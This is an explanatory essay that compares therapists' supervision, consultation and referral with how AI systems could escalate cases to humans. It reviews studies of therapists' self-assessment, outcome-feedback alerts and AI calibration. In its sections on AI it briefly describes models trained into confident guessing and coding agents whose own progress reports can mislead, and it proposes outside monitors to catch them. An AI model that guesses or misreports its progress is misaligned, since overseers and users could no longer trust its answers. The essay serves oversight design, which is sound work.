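# Clinical supervision, consultation and referral as models for how AI systems escalate to humans

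## How therapists use supervision, consultation and referral

Psychotherapists treat anxiety, depression and many other problems, usually alone with the patient, and no therapist is trained to handle them all. They have three established ways to involve someone else in a case. In clinical supervision, a senior clinician regularly reviews a therapist's cases and shares responsibility for the work. In consultation, a therapist asks a colleague for advice on a case but remains responsible for it. In referral, the therapist passes some or all of the patient's care to another clinician or service. All three are forms of escalation, which means bringing a human with more competence or authority into a case, whether by asking a question or handing the case over. AI systems now talk with people about the same problems, and their developers have to decide when and how a system should bring in a human.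 Therapists' practice is one possible model for those decisions.

Supervision, consultation and referral differ mainly in who answers for the patient afterwards. When a trainee sees patients under supervision, it is mainly the supervisor. Zornes and Sheafer, in *Ethical and Effective Clinical Supervision*, describe the supervisor as a teacher and mentor who is also "ultimately responsible for the wellbeing of the patient". The trainee takes the supervisor's guidance into the next session and then reports again. A therapist who consults a colleague gets an opinion from someone who has usually never met the patient, and she still decides what to do in the next session. In a referral, responsibility passes to another clinician. The therapist finds a suitable service, obtains the patient's agreement, sends the information the service needs, and stops treating the problem once the new clinician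 has taken it on. If the referral is partial, she remains responsible for the rest of the treatment. For example, a psychiatrist may take over a patient's medication while the weekly sessions continue.

Usage is less consistent than these definitions suggest. The HPCA, a health authority in the Australian state of New South Wales, separates the supervision of students and other psychologists in training from the "professional supervision" of fully registered psychologists, which it also calls peer consultation (*Guidelines for supervision*, 2025). It has further guidelines for practitioners who must accept supervision after a council, board or tribunal has dealt with their case. So "supervision" can mean oversight by a senior who shares responsibility for the case, discussion with a colleague, or a condition on the right to practise.

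*The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of supervision as a working alliance in which the therapist gives an account or a recording of her work, reflects on it, and receives feedback and, where appropriate, guidance. The paper lists three functions. Quality control means that someone other than the therapist checks whether the patient is getting acceptable care. Maintaining and developing competence prepares the therapist to work without help in the future. Facilitating effective practice means helping with the current treatment, for instance when it has stalled. These functions can conflict, since a supervisor who takes over every hard case protects the patients but teaches the trainee little. The American Psychological Association's *APA Guidelines for Clinical Supervision in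 Health Service Psychology* (2025) treat supervision as a distinct competence that requires dedicated training, so being a good therapist does not by itself qualify someone to supervise. The evidence that supervision improves patients' symptoms is weaker than supervision's standing in the profession would suggest.

### What the professional codes require

Psychologists in the United States work under the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). The association can expel members who violate its standards, and licensing boards can also impose sanctions. The code's basic rule is that psychologists practise only within their competence, which may come from education, training, supervised experience, consultation, study or professional experience. Consulting a colleague can therefore widen the range of work a psychologist may properly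 take on.

The duty to refer is narrow. When effective work depends on understanding factors such as a patient's age, culture, disability or language, psychologists must get the training, experience, consultation or supervision they need, or make an appropriate referral. Under the code's general principles, psychologists also consult, refer to and cooperate with other professionals as far as the people they serve need it, but these principles are aspirations, and the association does not punish anyone for falling short of them.

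The association is firmer about ending treatment. Its standard is that psychologists end therapy when it is reasonably clear that the patient no longer needs it, is not likely to benefit, or is being harmed by it. They normally counsel the patient about the ending first and suggest other providers as appropriate. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, in *Termination and Abandonment*, interprets this standard as also relevant to a therapist who no longer has the competence the patient's treatment requires.

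None of this defines where a psychologist's competence ends. Much depends on the word "reasonable", which the American Psychological Association defines as the prevailing judgment of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances, given what the psychologist knew or should have known. Because the definition includes what she should have known, a therapist who misses what her peers would have caught can fall short of the standard even if she never felt any doubt.

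The association also lets psychologists work outside their competence when people would otherwise go without help. In an emergency, psychologists may treat people whose problems they have no training for, and they stop when the emergency ends or a suitable service becomes available. Outside emergencies, a psychologist with closely related training may do much the same if she makes a reasonable effort to acquire the missing competence.

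This 2017 text is still in force, although it is being revised. The American Psychological Association's (APA) draft *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) has a new section of technology standards and lists artificial intelligence among the areas the code applies to. The APA Ethics Code Task Force (2025) received more than 2,650 comments on the draft and planned another draft. *Ethics Committee Presents*, the APA's programme of sessions for August 2026, still referred to a "current draft". A month later, *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026) cited the 2017 version as the Ethics Code.

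In the United States, counsellors are a separate profession with their own code, the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014). It has sections on professional responsibility, relationships with other professionals, and supervision, training and teaching. This code is also due for replacement. On its page for the new *ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), the association promised the final version for fall 2026.

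Members of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), the country's largest professional body in the field, have had to follow its *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026) since 3 November 2026, the date set in *Preparing for the 2026 Ethical Framework*. They must be competent to deliver the services they offer, and they must discuss in supervision whether they are competent to work with particular groups of clients. They consult their supervisor regularly about ethical dilemmas, and they must be able to explain an ethical decision afterwards, including how they reviewed it and with whom.

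The British arrangement differs from the American one in that practising members in general, not only trainees, must have regular supervision, and it must be independent of line management. The supervisor of an experienced counsellor may carry little or no responsibility for her clients, so BACP requires the two of them to agree who holds the key responsibilities. The framework contains no explicit duty to refer. A counsellor who finds a case beyond her competence has to work out that she should refer the client by applying the rule on competence, the principle of doing no harm, and the principle of transparency, under which clients should know what alternatives may be available. If the work ends, she gives reasonable notice where that is safe and tries to limit the disruption.

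### One case, from first doubt to referral

In a fictional case, a trainee psychologist at an American university clinic is treating a twenty-year-old student for anxiety. At the outset she told the patient that she was in training and gave her supervisor's name, as the American Psychological Association requires when the supervisor is legally responsible for the treatment. The supervisor may delegate only work that she can do competently, either independently or with the supervision she is getting, and he must make sure that she does it competently. He can delegate this treatment because she has treated anxiety before.

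In the fifth session, the patient says she has made herself vomit after dinner most days since the spring. Some weeks earlier she had mentioned skipping lunch, which the trainee attributed to nerves. Now the trainee asks how often the vomiting happens and whether the patient has ever fainted, and writes down the answers. She does not start treating the problem, because she has never treated an eating disorder and her plan for the anxiety doesn't allow for one. She tells the patient that she wants to discuss this with her supervisor, and rings him that afternoon instead of waiting for their weekly meeting.

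The supervisor listens to the recording and agrees that the sessions cannot go on as before. Before deciding whether to refer the patient, he has the trainee telephone a colleague who specialises in eating disorders. He has no special knowledge of them either, and he does not know how soon a physician should see the patient or whether the anxiety treatment would help or hinder in the meantime. The trainee leaves out the patient's name and gives only the detail the question needs, as the rule on confidentiality requires when psychologists consult. The specialist recommends a medical check within days and specialised treatment for the eating disorder, and thinks that the anxiety work can continue if the two therapists keep in touch. The supervisor and the trainee remain responsible for the patient and can decide against this advice.

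The supervisor and trainee decide to refer the patient. The trainee brings her next appointment forward, explains what the eating disorder service does and why the clinic cannot do it, and asks her permission to send a summary. The trainee and patient book the medical check and the first appointment with the service during the session. The service will take over treatment of the eating disorder, and the trainee will continue treating her anxiety under supervision. Until the service has seen the patient, the supervisor regards her as the clinic's responsibility, and the trainee checks that she went.

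The case could have gone wrong at almost any point. The trainee might have kept attributing the skipped lunches to nerves alone, or she might have recognized the problem but been too embarrassed to tell her supervisor. She might have received good advice but kept treating a patient she should have referred. She might have referred the patient at the first missed lunch, which would have used up a specialist's appointment and taken the patient away from a therapist she had begun to trust. Or she might have done everything properly until the last step, then given the patient a phone number and never learned that the patient didn't call.

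### The same steps for an AI system

The argument for extending this practice to AI begins with accountability. Cooper and colleagues hold that a qualified human keeps final responsibility for clinical decisions, whatever informed them. They wrote as a work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy and were not setting policy for its parent, the American Psychological Association. They also point out that AI tools lack experience, training and supervision. People use the tools anyway, and the group cites a finding that one in five adolescents turn to AI for mental health reasons. If a human has to answer for what happens, and the system that talks to the person has no supervisor, an obvious remedy is to give it one, or at least a way to reach someone who can do a supervisor's work.

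That last step is an inference from the group's premises, and the group is pessimistic about how much AI could do with such a route. Its members doubt that AI systems can recognise when someone is at risk of self-harm, and they expect the systems to struggle with practical tasks in a crisis, such as dealing with emergency departments. Tests can settle whether they are right. The group's deeper objection is that a model has nothing at stake in what happens to the patient, and it thinks better systems won't change that. This is an argument against letting an AI system replace the therapist, but a much weaker one against a system that passes cases to people who do have something at stake, and if anything it is a reason to build such a system.

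An AI system is more comparable to a trainee than to a qualified therapist. A therapist who consults a colleague keeps responsibility for the case, whereas an AI system has no professional responsibility. The company that runs it and any clinician who uses it do have some; BACP, for example, forbids its members to outsource their decisions to AI tools. The working arrangement of consultation can still carry over, with the system continuing the conversation while a human advises, provided that someone has agreed beforehand to do so. As in supervision, a person who reviews a system's conversations provides quality control, but the system becomes more competent only if its developer uses the reviewed cases to improve it.

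The trainee's case supplies five questions to ask of any AI system that may need to bring in a person.

1. Does the system notice? The decisive sign was a remark about dinner in a conversation about anxiety. A system has to pick up such a sign when the user has come about something else and has not asked for help with it.

2. Does it tell anyone? A system can detect a problem and have no human to report it to, or mention it only to the user. For the patient, that differs little from a trainee who keeps her doubts to herself.

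3. Does it ask or hand over? Asking leaves the person with a helper who already knows the story. A handoff, the transfer of a person with information and responsibility from one helper to another, brings in more competence but breaks the thread.

4. Where is its threshold? If a system escalates every skipped lunch, it uses up the time of the people it calls on. If it waits for certainty, it will miss patients like this one. The right setting also depends on what else is available, as it does for the psychologist in an emergency, because a system that withdraws may leave the person with nobody.

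5. Does the person reach help? A helpline number on a screen is an offer of help. To find out whether it worked, someone has to learn whether the person spoke to anyone at the other end.

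## Recognising that a case is going beyond one's competence

The trainee in the fictional case realised that she needed help because her patient told her about the vomiting. The need is usually harder to recognise, because patients get worse slowly over several weeks or fail to improve, and no single session marks the point at which the therapist should seek help. The professional codes leave it to the therapist to notice, at least at first, so whether anyone else hears of the case depends on how she judges her own work.

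### How therapists judge their own work

Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012), in *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, mailed a survey to 500 private practitioners, from psychiatrists to family therapists. The 129 who answered rated their own skill as a percentile among colleagues with similar credentials. The average rating was the 80th percentile. A quarter rated themselves at the 90th or higher, and nobody chose below the 50th. On average, they believed 77% of their patients improved and fewer than 4% got worse, and nearly half said none of their patients got worse. For comparison, Walfish and colleagues cite a sample of 6,000 patients in routine care, of whom about a third improved and 8% got worse.

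Only 26% of the practitioners replied, and the survey did not measure their patients' outcomes, so any one of them may have rated themselves accurately. Their ratings are harder to believe as a group, because half of any profession is below its median. Either the weaker half did not reply, or many of those who did overrated themselves. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, a therapist who assumes that she is equally effective with everyone may take on patients she should not, and may not refer them.

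Therapists who misjudge their overall skill could still judge particular patients well. Hannan, Lambert and colleagues tested this directly in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), and Lambert describes the procedure in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (2015). For three weeks, 20 trainees and 20 experienced therapists recorded after every session whether they thought the patient would end treatment worse off than at the start, and whether the patient was worse off that day. They knew the purpose of the study, which questionnaire would define deterioration, where its cut-offs were, and that about 8% of patients would probably deteriorate, but they did not see the scores.

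The therapists saw 550 patients and predicted that three would deteriorate. Forty did. Only one of the three predictions was correct, and a trainee made it. The experienced therapists, who averaged ten years of practice after their doctorates, identified none of the cases. If the group had applied the 8% figure to its own caseload, it would have named about 44 patients, though not necessarily the right ones. The therapists apparently believed that the figure applied to patients in general but not to their own.

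The therapists were better at recognising how patients were doing on the day. Lambert's *Presidential address* (2007), an earlier account of the same study, reports that they correctly identified 16 patients who were worse at a given session than at the start, but did not treat this as a sign of how the treatment would end. Part of the failure was therefore in forecasting rather than observation, and a therapist who asked for help whenever a patient seemed worse would have done much better than one who waited until she expected the treatment to fail.

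*Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?* (Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar result from case notes, without asking therapists to predict anything. The study used records from a large university counselling centre where patients filled in the same questionnaire before each session but therapists got no systematic alerts. At 70 sessions, a patient scored at least 14 points worse than at intake, which is more than measurement error would explain. Therapists noted a deterioration for 15 of these sessions. For six they recorded the score but nothing else about the patient's progress, for eight they wrote that the patient was unchanged or better, and for 41 they did not mention progress.

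Hatfield and colleagues recognised that a therapist with a full caseload may not remember at the fifth session how a client seemed at the first, so they also looked at cases in which the score had worsened by 30 points or more since the previous session. Therapists noted a deterioration in 13 of these 41 cases. Some may have noticed more than they wrote down, but a note that omits such a large change doesn't help a supervisor or the next clinician.

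The same records show what therapists did next. In the first review, 21 notes recorded either a deterioration or the score. Five of these mentioned a referral for medication, two mentioned consulting a colleague, and five said that treatment would continue as usual. After the sudden falls, therapists made eight medication referrals and no consultations. Nobody in either group transferred a patient to another therapist. When Hatfield and colleagues surveyed a separate sample of 36 psychologists, 28% said they consult a peer when a patient gets worse and 19% said they refer the patient to another clinician. The two samples came from different settings, and only 13% of the psychologists approached returned the survey, so the difference between what therapists say they do and what they did is suggestive at best.

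### A curve, a boundary and an alert

The main alternative to relying on clinicians' own judgement is to compare each patient's progress with that of earlier patients who started out equally unwell. Lambert, a psychologist at Brigham Young University, developed the best-known version and is a partner in the company that sells it.

Before every session, the patient spends about five minutes filling in a questionnaire. Lambert's questionnaire has 45 items on symptoms, relationships and daily roles. Total scores range from 0 to 180, and higher scores mean more distress. People outside treatment average 45 and outpatients about 81. A score of 63 or less counts as normal functioning, and a change of 14 points counts as reliable, meaning it is too large to be explained by measurement error.

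The second step is to estimate the expected recovery curve. Lambert's group sorted the records of 11,492 patients by intake score into 50 bands of at least 220 patients each, and fitted a curve of typical session-by-session scores for each band. The curves fall steeply at first, then flatten, because patients tend to improve most in the early sessions.

Two boundaries lie above the curve. The yellow boundary marks the 15% of patients doing worst for their starting score and point in treatment, and the red boundary marks the worst 10%. Lambert puts the yellow boundary at about one standard deviation above expectation, or roughly 14 points, though it varies with the starting score.

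Finally, the software compares each new score with the boundaries and sends the therapist a message. Green means carry on, yellow means attend to the patient's progress, and red means the treatment may be heading for failure and the therapist should consider a different course. A patient who has crossed either boundary is called "not on track".

Suppose a man starts treatment with a score of 80, and patients like him typically improve by five points each time the number of sessions doubles. If the yellow boundary is 14 points above the curve and the red one is 18 points above it, his course might run as follows. The numbers are invented, but the boundaries' distances from the curve roughly match Lambert's description.

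| Session | Expected score | Yellow from | Red from | His score | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | – | – | 80 | – |
| 2 | 75 | 89 | 93 | 78 | Green |
| 4 | 70 | 84 | 88 | 83 | Green |
| 5 | 68 | 82 | 86 | 85 | Yellow |
| 8 | 65 | 79 | 83 | 88 | Red |

At the fifth session he is only five points worse than when he began, and a therapist who compared the two scores would reasonably see no change. The alert comes because he should have improved by about 12 points by then. Even at the eighth session his score is below 94, the 14-point rise that would count as deterioration, so his therapist still has time to act.

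Published accounts differ on how many deteriorating patients the method identified in the comparison with the 40 therapists. The abstract by Hannan and colleagues gives 100% by the end of treatment and 85% by the third session. Lambert gave 77% in 2007 and 36 out of 40 in 2015. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* (De Wilde Brand, Clarke and Arntz, 2022) describes a second sample in the original study, in which 36 of 492 patients deteriorated and the method identified 86% of them by the third session. The abstract probably refers to that sample, and the 36 in Lambert's later account may have been taken from it by mistake. Even at the lowest figure, the method identified about 31 of the 40 deteriorating patients, while the therapists identified one.

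The comparison gave the software an advantage, because it predicted a questionnaire score from earlier scores on the same questionnaire, and the therapists could not see those earlier scores. Lambert concedes that a broader set of outcome measures would have been a better test. He also mentions that the software raised many false alarms, but does not say how many.

Lambert's typical figures across several studies are a sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) of about 88% and a positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true) of about 20%. If 80 of 1,000 patients are going to deteriorate, the system catches about 70 of them and misses ten. It also raises about 280 false alarms, four for every correct one. (Lambert's figure of 80% for overall accuracy would imply fewer, about 190.) Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a system that never raised an alarm would be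 right about 92% of the patients but would catch none who deteriorate.

Many of the false alarms still concern patients who are doing badly. *Collecting Client Feedback* (Lambert and Shimokawa, 2011) reports on not-on-track patients whose therapists received no alerts. Twenty per cent deteriorated, 22% made a clinically significant improvement, and more than half did neither. A therapist who reviews such a case because of a false alarm has not necessarily wasted her time. How many false alarms a service should tolerate depends partly on how much work each one takes.

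The method measures whether a treatment is working, which is not quite the same as whether the therapist is competent to give it. Lambert finds that about a third of patients who are not on track have problems within the therapy, such as a poor relationship with the therapist or weak motivation. Another third have problems outside it, such as a lack of support or a bad turn of events, and the rest have both. A more skilled therapist might not help a patient who has just lost his job. A patient can also need a specialist even while his scores improve. The student with the eating disorder, for example, might well have reported less anxiety each week. Lambert and Shimokawa also warn that patients sometimes have reasons to overstate or understate their problems, which can make the curve inaccurate.

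### What an alert achieves

An accurate alert is of little value to patients unless it improves their outcomes. Lambert and Shimokawa claimed that feedback systems like theirs can halve the number of patients who deteriorate. The claim rests largely on *Enhancing treatment outcome of patients at risk of treatment failure* (Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart, 2010), which pooled data from six studies. Among patients who were not on track, 20% deteriorated when therapists got no feedback, 9% when therapists got feedback, and 6% when therapists also got tools for working out what was wrong. But these figures count only patients who received and completed the treatment as planned. When patients saw the feedback as well as their therapists, 15% deteriorated, and that difference from ordinary treatment could have been due to chance.

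A much larger analysis by De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration*, combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients and found a much smaller effect. Feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations compared with no feedback. That is less than four points on Lambert's questionnaire, where outpatients' scores have a standard deviation of about 25. The effect was hardly any larger (0.17) for not-on-track patients, even though the alerts are meant for them. The deterioration rate was 5.4% without feedback and 4.6% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

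The two results are hard to reconcile, even though the halving applies only to not-on-track patients and the 5.4% to all patients. If alerts reached 88% of the patients who were going to deteriorate and halved the rate among them, the overall rate should have fallen from 5.4% to about 3%. The discrepancy is partly because many of the 58 studies gave therapists only raw scores, with no recovery curve or alert. In the studies that used recovery curves, feedback lowered the odds of deterioration by about a quarter, a worthwhile reduction but smaller than a halving.

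The choice of studies probably accounts for much of the rest. Lambert's own group ran all six studies in the earlier analysis, five of them at college counselling centres. De Jong and colleagues found smaller effects in not-on-track patients when no developer of the feedback system had taken part in the research. Across all patients, the effect was 0.19 when researchers measured success with the same questionnaire that supplied the feedback, and 0.08 when they used a different one. Patients who discuss a score with their therapist every week may answer the questionnaire differently without feeling much better. The larger analysis is the safer guide, and the early claim is not a sound forecast for a new service.

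Later work has not reproduced the early figures. *Using progress feedback to enhance treatment outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas, Wolpert and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists a 2023 meta-analysis of 39 studies by Rognstad and colleagues, which put the effect at 0.14 overall and 0.29 for patients who were not on track. The second figure is more encouraging, but its margin of error runs from 0.11 to 0.46. La Tona and colleagues (2026) have published the protocol of an Italian trial in routine care, where such systems have to work without their inventors' involvement.

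The support therapists receive with an alert seems to matter more than the alert itself. In the 2021 analysis, the effect for not-on-track patients was 0.04 when therapists saw raw scores, 0.12 when they saw scores against a recovery curve, and 0.36 when an alert also opened a set of clinical support tools. Only six studies tested the tools, and most comparisons were between studies rather than within them, so differences between settings may account for some of the tools' apparent benefit. Still, one would expect this order, because a therapist who sees a red message learns that something is wrong but not what, and if she already knew what it was, she would probably have acted on it.

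The support tools in Lambert's system begin with a second questionnaire, which only patients who are not on track fill in. Its 40 items cover the relationship with the therapist, motivation, social support and stressful events. The therapist sees which areas fall below a cut-off and which answers put them there. A low answer to an item such as "My therapist seems glad to see me" gives her something to change at the next session. She then uses a decision tree to work through possible causes in order, including a wrong diagnosis and a need for medication, with suggestions for each.

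Lambert and Shimokawa give the example of a first-year student in therapy for anxiety about her grades. As her wedding approached, her questionnaire scores worsened and the system sent a red alert. Her therapist already knew about the wedding and had attributed her reliance on him to dependence. The second questionnaire pointed to a problem with social support, and he then discovered how strongly her parents disapproved of the marriage. He switched to helping her repair relations with them, and her scores improved.

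*Why do patients go off track?* (Schilling, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes a newer German system that links the alert more closely to the tools. From the sixth session, it recalculates the patient's boundary every week, using the most similar patients with good outcomes in an archive of 1,234. When the patient crosses the boundary, the therapist gets an email and access to tools for those areas in which the patient's answers are also worrying. If the patient gives a high answer to a question about suicide, the system alerts the clinician at once, whether or not the patient has crossed the boundary. The tools cannot explain every case. Schilling and colleagues cite earlier work with Lambert's second questionnaire in which more than 40% of not-on-track patients had no area below the cut-off. In these cases, the therapist knows that the treatment is failing but has no indication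 why, so it is a good time to ask a supervisor.

De Jong and colleagues describe a British trial in which Delgadillo and colleagues (2018) gave one group of therapists access to signals that a patient was not on track. Those therapists' not-on-track patients did better than the other group's. But the therapists had also learned to work through obstacles with their supervisors, so the improvement can't be credited to the signals alone. Other trials found no benefit from signals by themselves, and one suggested that they can demoralise therapists who don't know how to respond to them.

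Many therapists also ignore the feedback. According to the 2025 review, up to half of the clinicians in some trials did not use it in their decisions, and in one trial a third never opened a report. Some worry that managers will use the scores to judge them. Others think, sometimes rightly, that the questionnaires are too crude for the patient in front of them.

### Whether AI systems know when they do not know

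Judging its own competence is also a problem for an AI system, and researchers usually study it one question at a time. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A calibrated system could escalate whenever its confidence fell below a set level. But even a system with a usable estimate of its confidence may not act on it, because training may have rewarded it for answering anyway.

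Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests encourage models to guess when they are unsure. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Developers who train their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess. The paper proposes stating a confidence level *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. If *t* is 75%, the deduction is three points. A model that is 60% sure would then lose an average of 0.6 points by answering, so it does better to abstain. Answering improves its expected score only when it is more than 75% sure.

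OpenAI, where several of the researchers worked, published a comparison to go with the paper. On a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model scored slightly better on accuracy, the usual measure, but gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

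Those models are now old, but current ones still differ. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly, which the firm calls the "hallucination rate". *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October 2026, gives a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November 2026, gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Effort settings varied, so small differences would mean little, but these are large. Leading developers have evidently made different choices about getting their models to hold back from guessing, or had different success at it.

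The rate leaves out the questions a model answers correctly, so it does not show how often a user gets a wrong answer. For example, a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the others gives about six wrong answers, while one that answers 40 correctly and guesses on 11% of the others gives about seven. For escalation, though, the rate is the more useful figure, because it covers exactly the cases in which the system should have called on someone else.

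A low rate on factual questions also does not prove that a system would notice a failing case. The therapists in the study by Hannan and colleagues misjudged where a person was heading over several months, and their own part in it, rather than a fact they could have looked up. A model could give a careful and well-calibrated reply to every message from a user who is getting steadily worse. To notice the decline, it would have to compare this week with last month, which a test of separate questions does not reward.

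### What could take the place of the recovery curve

If therapists with years of training need an outside measure, it would be rash to build an AI system that relies on its own estimate of a case's difficulty. The recovery curve was useful because the signal came from the patient and the standard of comparison from other patients, so neither depended on the therapist's opinion of herself. An equivalent measure for AI systems should likewise not depend on the system's assessment of itself.

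The same method could be adapted for a system that people use repeatedly for emotional support. Users could fill in a short questionnaire at intervals, and the company could build curves of expected progress from earlier users with similar starting scores. Lambert needed about 11,000 patients, and a popular service would have that many users quickly. Choosing the right measure would be harder. Ratings of the conversation would be a poor measure, because a user can enjoy talking to a system while withdrawing from everyone else. The company would also have to follow up with people who stop answering, since some of them will have left because they got worse.

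Having another program read the conversations takes less effort, and none from the user, but Hatfield and colleagues' findings are a reason for caution. Therapists often failed to record that a patient was worse even when the questionnaire plainly showed it, so some of the evidence may not have come up in the conversation. A program that reads only the transcript would miss that evidence too. Reading the transcript and asking the user would probably work better together than either alone.

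In other kinds of work, outcomes can be measured without relying on anyone's account of how they feel. One example is the work of a coding agent, an AI system that repairs software faults by itself. If nine in ten comparable repairs pass their tests within 40 steps, an agent whose repair is still failing at step 60 is outside the usual range, whatever it reports about its progress. The developer can work out that range from past jobs and have the software call a human when the agent goes beyond it. This method is only as reliable as the tests, and it would not catch an agent that had quickly and confidently repaired the wrong thing.

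Developers can also ask a model the same question several times, or ask a second model, and escalate to a human when the answers disagree. This resembles getting a second opinion. It catches uncertain answers, but not errors the model makes every time, and a second model trained on similar material may make the same errors.

Any signal has to reach someone who can act on it. Software has an advantage over therapists, who can ignore an alert, because a developer can make it bring in a human every time a case crosses the boundary. Every false alarm then reaches a human too. Therapists gained most from alerts that indicated what was wrong, so the message should contain the scores over time, the answers that changed, and what the system has already tried.

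A curve also takes time, because it needs at least two measurements, and the German system waits for the sixth session. Many people will use a chatbot only once. For a first conversation or a sudden crisis, the better model is the single question about suicide whose answer goes straight to a clinician, provided the system also recognises suicidal thoughts that a user mentions unprompted.

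## What supervisors see, and whether supervision helps patients

A supervisor can act only on what he knows about. In the fictional case, he heard about the vomiting because the trainee rang him, and he could check her account because she had recorded the session. If she had said nothing, he would have had no reason to pick out that recording, and the treatment for anxiety would have continued.

### Four views of a session

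Most of what supervisors know comes from the therapist's own account. In a 2004 study by Fall and Sutton, cited by Cook, Welfare and Jones, American counsellors working towards a full licence relied on self-report 80% of the time, and used direct observation, recordings and live supervision about 10% of the time each. A therapist can describe a whole caseload in an hour, including what they thought and felt, which a camera does not record. But the supervisor hears about a problem only if the therapist notices it and decides to mention it.

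Case notes let a supervisor look into cases the therapist has not raised. But the therapist also writes the notes, and Hatfield and colleagues found that therapists' notes usually left out even a large deterioration in a patient's condition. A supervisor who reads the notes may find problems the therapist forgot to bring up, but will seldom find ones the therapist didn't notice.

A recording lets the supervisor hear the patient directly, including the remark about skipping lunch that the trainee attributed to nerves. But there isn't time to play every session. A therapist with 20 patients a week produces about 20 hours of recordings, and the counsellors in the survey by Cook and colleagues had about 65 minutes of supervision a week. Someone has to choose what to play, and if the therapist chooses, she can leave out the session that went badly. Listening also takes time away from discussing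 cases. This may explain why, in a trial by Monson and colleagues that Schreyer and colleagues describe, patients did about as well when their therapists had supervision with audio excerpts as when they had no supervision.

In live supervision, the supervisor watches the session as it happens. With the "bug-in-the-eye" method, the supervisor types short prompts on a screen that only the therapist can see, and so can change the course of the session during it. *Empirical research in clinical supervision* (Kühne, Maas and colleagues, 2019) summarises a 2016 trial by Weck and colleagues that compared this method with later video feedback, using 42 patients. Therapists who got live prompts showed more competence and had better relationships with their patients, but these differences were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the groups' starting levels. Patient outcomes did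 not differ significantly. In two small studies by Jakob and colleagues, participants valued the prompts, but the researchers also recorded split attention and stress.

There is little evidence that watching live works better than listening afterwards. In a 2012 trial by Smith and colleagues, counsellors learning motivational interviewing, a method often used for substance abuse, did better with live prompts than with no supervision. Kühne and colleagues report that the live prompts also worked better than supervision from tapes, but Schreyer and colleagues report no difference between the two. Live supervision also takes an hour of the supervisor's time for every hour of therapy. It cannot reveal what the patient hides from everyone, and the student with the eating disorder could have kept her secret from a camera as easily as from the trainee.

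### What supervisees leave out

Researchers have asked supervisees what they withhold from their supervisors. In a 1996 study of psychology trainees by Ladany and colleagues, 97.2% had withheld something, with an average of about eight omissions over 15 sessions. *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision* (Apostol, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 44% of these trainees had withheld a clinical mistake, such as forgetting to follow up a referral or not completing a risk assessment. In 2010, Mehr and colleagues asked 204 trainees about only their latest supervision session, and 84.3% had withheld something from it. Cook (2018) asked 110 counsellors in training whether they had ever withheld anything significant from their current supervisor, and 60% had. One had not told their supervisor about failing to ask a chronically suicidal client about suicidal thoughts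 during a session.

These percentages cover more than concealed errors. The trainees in Ladany's study most often withheld negative reactions to the supervisor, followed by personal issues, and clinical mistakes were less common than either. Žvelc and Žvelc, in *Supervisees’ experience of non-disclosure in psychotherapy supervision*, report that Ladany's group thought it healthy to leave out some personal matters, because trainees can't discuss everything and have to set priorities. They add that a personal matter belongs in supervision if it could affect the therapy.

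Cook and colleagues gave 107 counsellors a list of 30 things that a supervisee might withhold, and 95.3% had withheld at least part of one. The 13 items they most often withheld completely all concerned supervision itself. For instance, 22% had not mentioned a negative reaction to their supervisor's behaviour or attitudes, and 17% had not mentioned doubts about the supervisor's competence. Only one counsellor had completely withheld a clinical mistake.

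Partial withholding was much more common, and it affected matters directly relevant to escalation. Of the 103 counsellors who had made a clinical mistake, 32 had kept at least part of it from their supervisor, as had 49 of the 99 who had felt inadequate and 29 of the 44 who had behaved unprofessionally with a client. Feeling inadequate is often the first sign that a case is beyond a therapist's competence. However, the survey counted anything short of full disclosure as withholding, so some of these omissions may have been trivial. Only about one in ten of the counsellors who received the survey returned a usable answer.

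Trainees withhold information mainly because supervisors encourage them to talk about what troubles them most and then, as Cook points out, use the same information to evaluate them. The evaluation affects whether a trainee passes the placement, graduates and finds work. Apostol and colleagues reviewed eight interview and questionnaire studies, with 180 supervisees in all, in which people described protecting a supervisor's good opinion of them and avoiding subjects that might count against them. One psychologist had weighed the pros and cons of raising a matter and seen no benefit until a problem arose, when it is too late for a supervisor to prevent it.

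Supervisees in these studies spoke more freely to supervisors who were curious and willing to work things out together. They held back from those who seemed all-knowing or rigid, and from those who were also their managers. Some supervisees did not know what supervision was for, because nobody had explained it at the start. Interns in one study who had withheld something said they might have disclosed it if the supervisor had raised the subject. A Turkish trainee found it easier to be open when the supervisor asked how a client had made them feel.

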